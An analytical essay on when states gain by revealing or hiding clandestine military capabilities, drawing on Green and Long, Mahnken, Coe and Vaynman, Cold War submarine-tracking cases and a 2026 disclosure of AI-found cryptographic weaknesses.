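A rival can learn little about a hidden upgrade from data centres, survey ships or labelling contracts. The owner knows what it has and could announce it. Suppose new software lets a government find its rival's launchers under camouflage nets. A rival that knew this might back down in a crisis. It might also move its launchers into sheds, which would make the software worthless.

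Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these hidden upgrades clandestine capabilities. Unlike a new tank, a clandestine capability may stop working altogether once the enemy learns about it. The paper's title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it. The owner of a real capability could announce it without explaining how it works, but the rival would probably not believe the claim.

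### When it pays to tell a rival

Most earlier scholars thought that states have little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that this view overlooks long peacetime rivalries, in which looking strong can bring political gains. They expect a state's choice to depend on whether the capability is unique, meaning the owner has no other way to do the same job, and on how well the rival would respond.

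A simple inequality captures the logic. The owner gains by revealing the capability if

B > W × p × q × (1 − r)

Here B is the political gain, W is the capability's value in a war, p is the chance that war comes while the capability is still useful, q is the chance that the rival would counter it once told, and r is the share of its value that the owner could recover by other means.

Suppose a capability would be worth 100 in a war (W) and the chance of war (p) is 5 percent. If the capability is unique and the rival would have a 90 percent chance of countering it once revealed, the expected loss from revealing it is 4.5. If the owner could recover 80 percent of the value by other means and the rival would have only a 30 percent chance of countering it, the expected loss is 0.3. A political gain worth 1 would justify revealing the replaceable capability but not the unique one. In a crisis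 with a 50 percent chance of war, the expected losses would rise to 45 and 3, and the same gain would justify revealing neither.

Green and Long's 2017 article gives an example of a concealed capability and a revealed one. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command networks, including those for nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. In 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. Both cases fit the theory, although the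 evidence for CANOPY WING comes from a rival's intelligence service.

Their main test is American submarine tracking. In the 1960s the United States had a large lead, which it kept secret and which the Soviets could reduce by quieting their submarines. Until the late 1970s even top-secret Navy papers did not mention the trailing of missile submarines, according to *Cold War Cat and Mouse*, an account on the Submarine Force Museum's website. But a memorandum accompanying the Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would infer from official American statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Moscow could therefore learn of American intentions without learning how often the tracking succeeded.

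Green and Long conclude that this history confirms both of their predictions, but their explanation is hard to separate from a simpler one. The Walker spy ring had already told the Soviets a great deal, so American officials had less left to protect when they became more open in the 1980s.

The theory suggests that the United States should be fairly relaxed about disclosing the W76-1 fuze, because Russia cannot quickly strengthen its silos and other American missiles can also destroy them. It suggests more secrecy about software that recognises launchers, because crews could easily defeat it by hiding the launchers in sheds or changing their routines. States therefore often have the most reason to hide the upgrades that outsiders find hardest to see.

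### Showing the effect and hiding the method

In *Article Review 145* (2020), the naval strategist James Holmes objects that a state need not choose between revealing everything about a capability and revealing nothing. A navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without disclosing how its sensors and missiles work. Green and Long had discussed this option in 2017. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. The public evidence for the deception, however, comes largely from one of its architects.

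The method is harder to hide when the upgrade is detection software. The most convincing demonstration would be to send the rival a list of where the rival's launchers were on a recent day. The rival's officers could compare the list with their own records, see which hiding places had worked, and use those from then on.

Holmes adds that a force may perform badly with a weapon it has never practised using. In the 1860s France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that its army had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun had minimal effect in the war with Prussia. Secrecy also affects planning. Green and Long report that American war games sometimes include secret programmes, which one participant called "magic pixie dust", and that players must take their effects on trust. A president could first learn of a launcher-finding program during the crisis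 in which advisers propose relying on it.

Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters that includes a reply from Green and Long, warn that disclosure can also help the technology spread. A rival that learns something is possible can copy it as well as counter it. Green and Long's framework can partly account for this risk by treating copying as another drawback of disclosure, to be weighed against the political gain. But their two variables describe a single rival, and a technology may spread to states that the owner was not trying to impress. The risk is especially high for software, because an engineer who knows the general approach may be able to reproduce it without a new factory.

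### Disclosure as a way to make rivals spend

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020) studies disclosure as a way to provoke a response. It distinguishes weapons developed openly, weapons kept secret and unveiled later, and demonstrations meant to influence a rival even if the weapon never enters service. The cases are the B-1 bomber, the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft, and the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile-defence tests in the early 1980s.

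The American bomber force shows how a state can benefit from provoking a rival's response. In an article for War on the Rocks, Mahnken says that American investment in bombers exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. The F-117 shows the benefit and the expense of delaying disclosure. It entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon acknowledged it only in 1988, after years of costly security. The Homing Overlay tests came close to a bluff. Congress's auditors reported in 1994 that the Pentagon had planned to blow up the target in the early tests if the interceptor passed near it, so that a miss would look like a hit. The Pentagon dropped the plan before the interceptor actually hit a target in 1984.

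Mahnken proposes several questions for deciding what to reveal, including how much the rival cares about the capability, how quickly and at what cost it could respond, and how soon the capability's owner could take the next step. Mahnken's suggestions include revealing new ways of connecting existing sensors and weapons, and hinting at breakthroughs, which may not exist, in finding hidden forces.

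Mahnken thinks it might help the United States if rivals worried about the security of their nuclear deterrent, because they would then move money from conventional forces into protecting it. That would be a good outcome if they spent the money on tunnels and quieter submarines, but they might instead build more warheads or prepare to launch on warning, which would put the United States in more danger. The proposal assumes that Washington can predict their response, although Mahnken warns that Americans understand China and Russia less well than they understood the Soviet Union in the late Cold War.

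### How hidden gains leak

A state that stays silent about an upgrade may still reveal it. Mahnken argues that commercial satellites, amateur observers and phone cameras have made new weapons harder to conceal. These mostly expose hardware, so to detect software changes a rival depends more on spies, careless statements and changes in behaviour.

Lecture slides by a Chinese rear admiral, which became public in 2017, revealed some Chinese plans, according to CIMSEC, a maritime security website. One slide showed a ship very similar to the Type 076 that a Shanghai shipyard later began to build. Another showed a surface ship firing a ballistic missile at other ships, a capability that a 2022 video confirmed. Outsiders could eventually check both slides against photographs or video, but they could not have checked a slide promising better sonar software that way.

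States also reveal secret upgrades by acting on them. For this reason, American submarine crews following up on a seabed detection used only passive methods. If an army learned to see through camouflage nets and then suddenly stopped relying on them for its own vehicles, an attentive rival might guess why. Procurement notices can also disclose the date and purpose of an upgrade, as with the American sonar programme, but they rarely disclose its performance.

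A lack of publications can also be a sign of secret weapons work. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, wrote to Stalin about the absence of fission papers from foreign journals. He had come across recent issues by chance, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. In 1940 Flyorov and a colleague had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own, and no American responded. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, recalled this lack of response as one reason the Soviets believed the Americans were building a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller, quotes his remark from a history by Herbert York.

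Flyorov was right, but Moscow already had better evidence. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian describes a British report, passed on by a Soviet agent in October 1941, with estimates that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium and take roughly two to three years to build. The Soviet leadership did nothing with it. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected a trap because the information from this group of spies seemed too good. Stalin ordered a study of the bomb's feasibility on 28 September 1942, after he received separate information about German work.

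Flyorov could infer from the missing articles only that a programme existed. Kurchatov, who saw the British report that autumn, could judge that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. A state looking for hidden software faces the same gap between knowing that a rival is working on something and knowing how well it works. Even an accurate report may not help if officials think the rival planted it.

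### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a recent case involving cryptography rather than nuclear forces, the discoverers had to make the same choice. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems, which include military command networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the agency said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but did not name the algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat.

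Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that the companies were also restricting access to the research.

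The companies wanted everyone to adopt the countermeasure, which is what the owner of a clandestine weapon fears. Because the countermeasure already existed, they could help defenders without publishing a method of attack. They could be more open when their findings threatened no system in use. In July, for example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher.

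Partial disclosure still helps attackers, because they learn that there is something to find. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. Even without a statement, a careful observer could have guessed that the companies had learned something alarming, because they moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

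Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew about the weaknesses before its rivals learned of them. An intelligence service that found such weaknesses itself would have a strong reason to keep them secret and read other states' messages for as long as it could. It would not need a new satellite or antenna to read messages it already intercepted.

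### Why inspection exposes too much

States could in principle agree to limit hidden upgrades and let inspectors check. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must show enough to prove compliance without showing so much that it endangers the inspected state. They find that this tension undermined arms control in the Cold War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in Iraq after 1991. Counting silos from orbit largely avoids the problem because it tells a rival where to aim but does not help the rival stop a missile.

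Proving compliance with a limit on software usually means revealing information that would help the other side. Suppose the United States promised China not to build software that could recognise Chinese launchers. To check, Chinese inspectors would have to run American programs on images of launchers and see which launchers the programs missed, which would show them what camouflage worked. They would also have to supply the images, which American engineers could keep as training data. Both governments would have reason to refuse. It was easier for the United States to offer to let Russia check the Aegis Ashore sites for Tomahawks because inspectors could look for a missile in a tube.

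In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difficulty of reaching agreements on some technologies to how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors must look closely. If the technology is everywhere, close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold. Image recognition meets both, since much the same program can count lorries for a retailer or launchers for a targeting staff. Intercontinental missiles have no such civilian counterpart, and states keep them in relatively few places.

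Governments can still restrict activities related to the software, such as testing against certain targets or sending attack submarines into certain waters. A rival could observe violations of these rules, but the rules would not stop a state from improving its analysis of the recordings and images it already has.

### Planning for upgrades that may not exist

Military planners who cannot verify a rival's software have to guess at its capabilities, and they tend to guess high. Past surprises encourage this. Mahnken notes that a state with a record of hiding capabilities and then unveiling them may gain a reputation for having more in reserve. After the United States revealed the F-117, Soviet planners had good reason to wonder whether it had other secret aircraft.

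Public statements from Moscow and Beijing express worry mostly about visible American capabilities. On 1 March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence. Russia's 2020 statement of its nuclear deterrence policy listed missile defences, precise non-nuclear weapons, armed drones and directed-energy weapons among the dangers it meant to counter. China's 2019 defence white paper accused the United States of undermining strategic stability by adding capacity in nuclear weapons, space, missile defence and cyber operations. Of the capabilities listed, only cyber operations would be nearly impossible for satellites to photograph. These public statements are poor evidence of what planners fear privately, because a government that suspected a secret American capability might not want to admit it.

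Some worst-case fears turn out to be wrong, as American fears about the Tallinn system did. In November 1985, after the exposure of Soviet spying on the US Navy, the American policy paper *The U.S. Submarine Fleet* warned that the Soviets might be gaining the means to destroy many American nuclear submarines in a surprise attack. Forty years later, Stefanick judged that American missile submarines were still extremely hard to detect. The warning may still have been reasonable in 1985, when outsiders could not tell how much the stolen secrets had helped the Soviets.

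Whether a hedge makes sense depends on the harm it does if the threat is imaginary. Suppose planners see a 10 percent chance that a rival has secretly learned to find their launchers, and a 1 percent chance each year that a rival with this ability would strike. The risk of a strike is then 0.1 percent a year. If preparing to launch on warning creates a 0.2 percent risk each year of starting a nuclear war by mistake, it is more dangerous than the threat, even if it would prevent every such strike. Planners who assume the worst treat the 10 percent as a certainty, so they put the risk of a strike at 1 percent a year and launch on warning looks safer to them. Sheds and tunnels cost money, but they are a better hedge because they cannot start a war by mistake.

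Hedges can also backfire in less dramatic ways. IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, excerpts collected by a veterans' association of the American listening network, describes Soviet precautions against tracking. Soviet missile submarines slowed to their quietest speed near the seabed arrays and occasionally changed course to check for pursuers. These precautions took few resources and did not require the Soviets to know how well the Americans could hear. The Soviet Navy also tried sending attack submarines as close escorts. It had to abandon the practice because the escorts were noisier than the missile submarines and gave away their position.

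Some hedges work only if the rival knows about them. Mahnken notes that for some time Moscow hid Perimeter, its system for retaliating after the death of its leaders. An American president who did not know about Perimeter would not have been deterred by it.

The US Navy insured its missile submarines against detection without waiting to learn what the Soviets could do. Rozmus, who helped set up the programme responsible, traces its origins in *SSBN Security*. Its researchers looked for every way an enemy might detect an American submarine and asked what countermeasure each would require. They based this work on what the laws of physics allowed, with little regard for what a detection system would cost, rather than on intelligence about Soviet equipment.

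A missile force can photograph its own launchers with the best sensors it can obtain and assume that a rival's software will extract everything the pictures contain. This guards against algorithms that nobody has reported. But it can be wasteful, because states will never manage to build many of the detectors that are physically possible.
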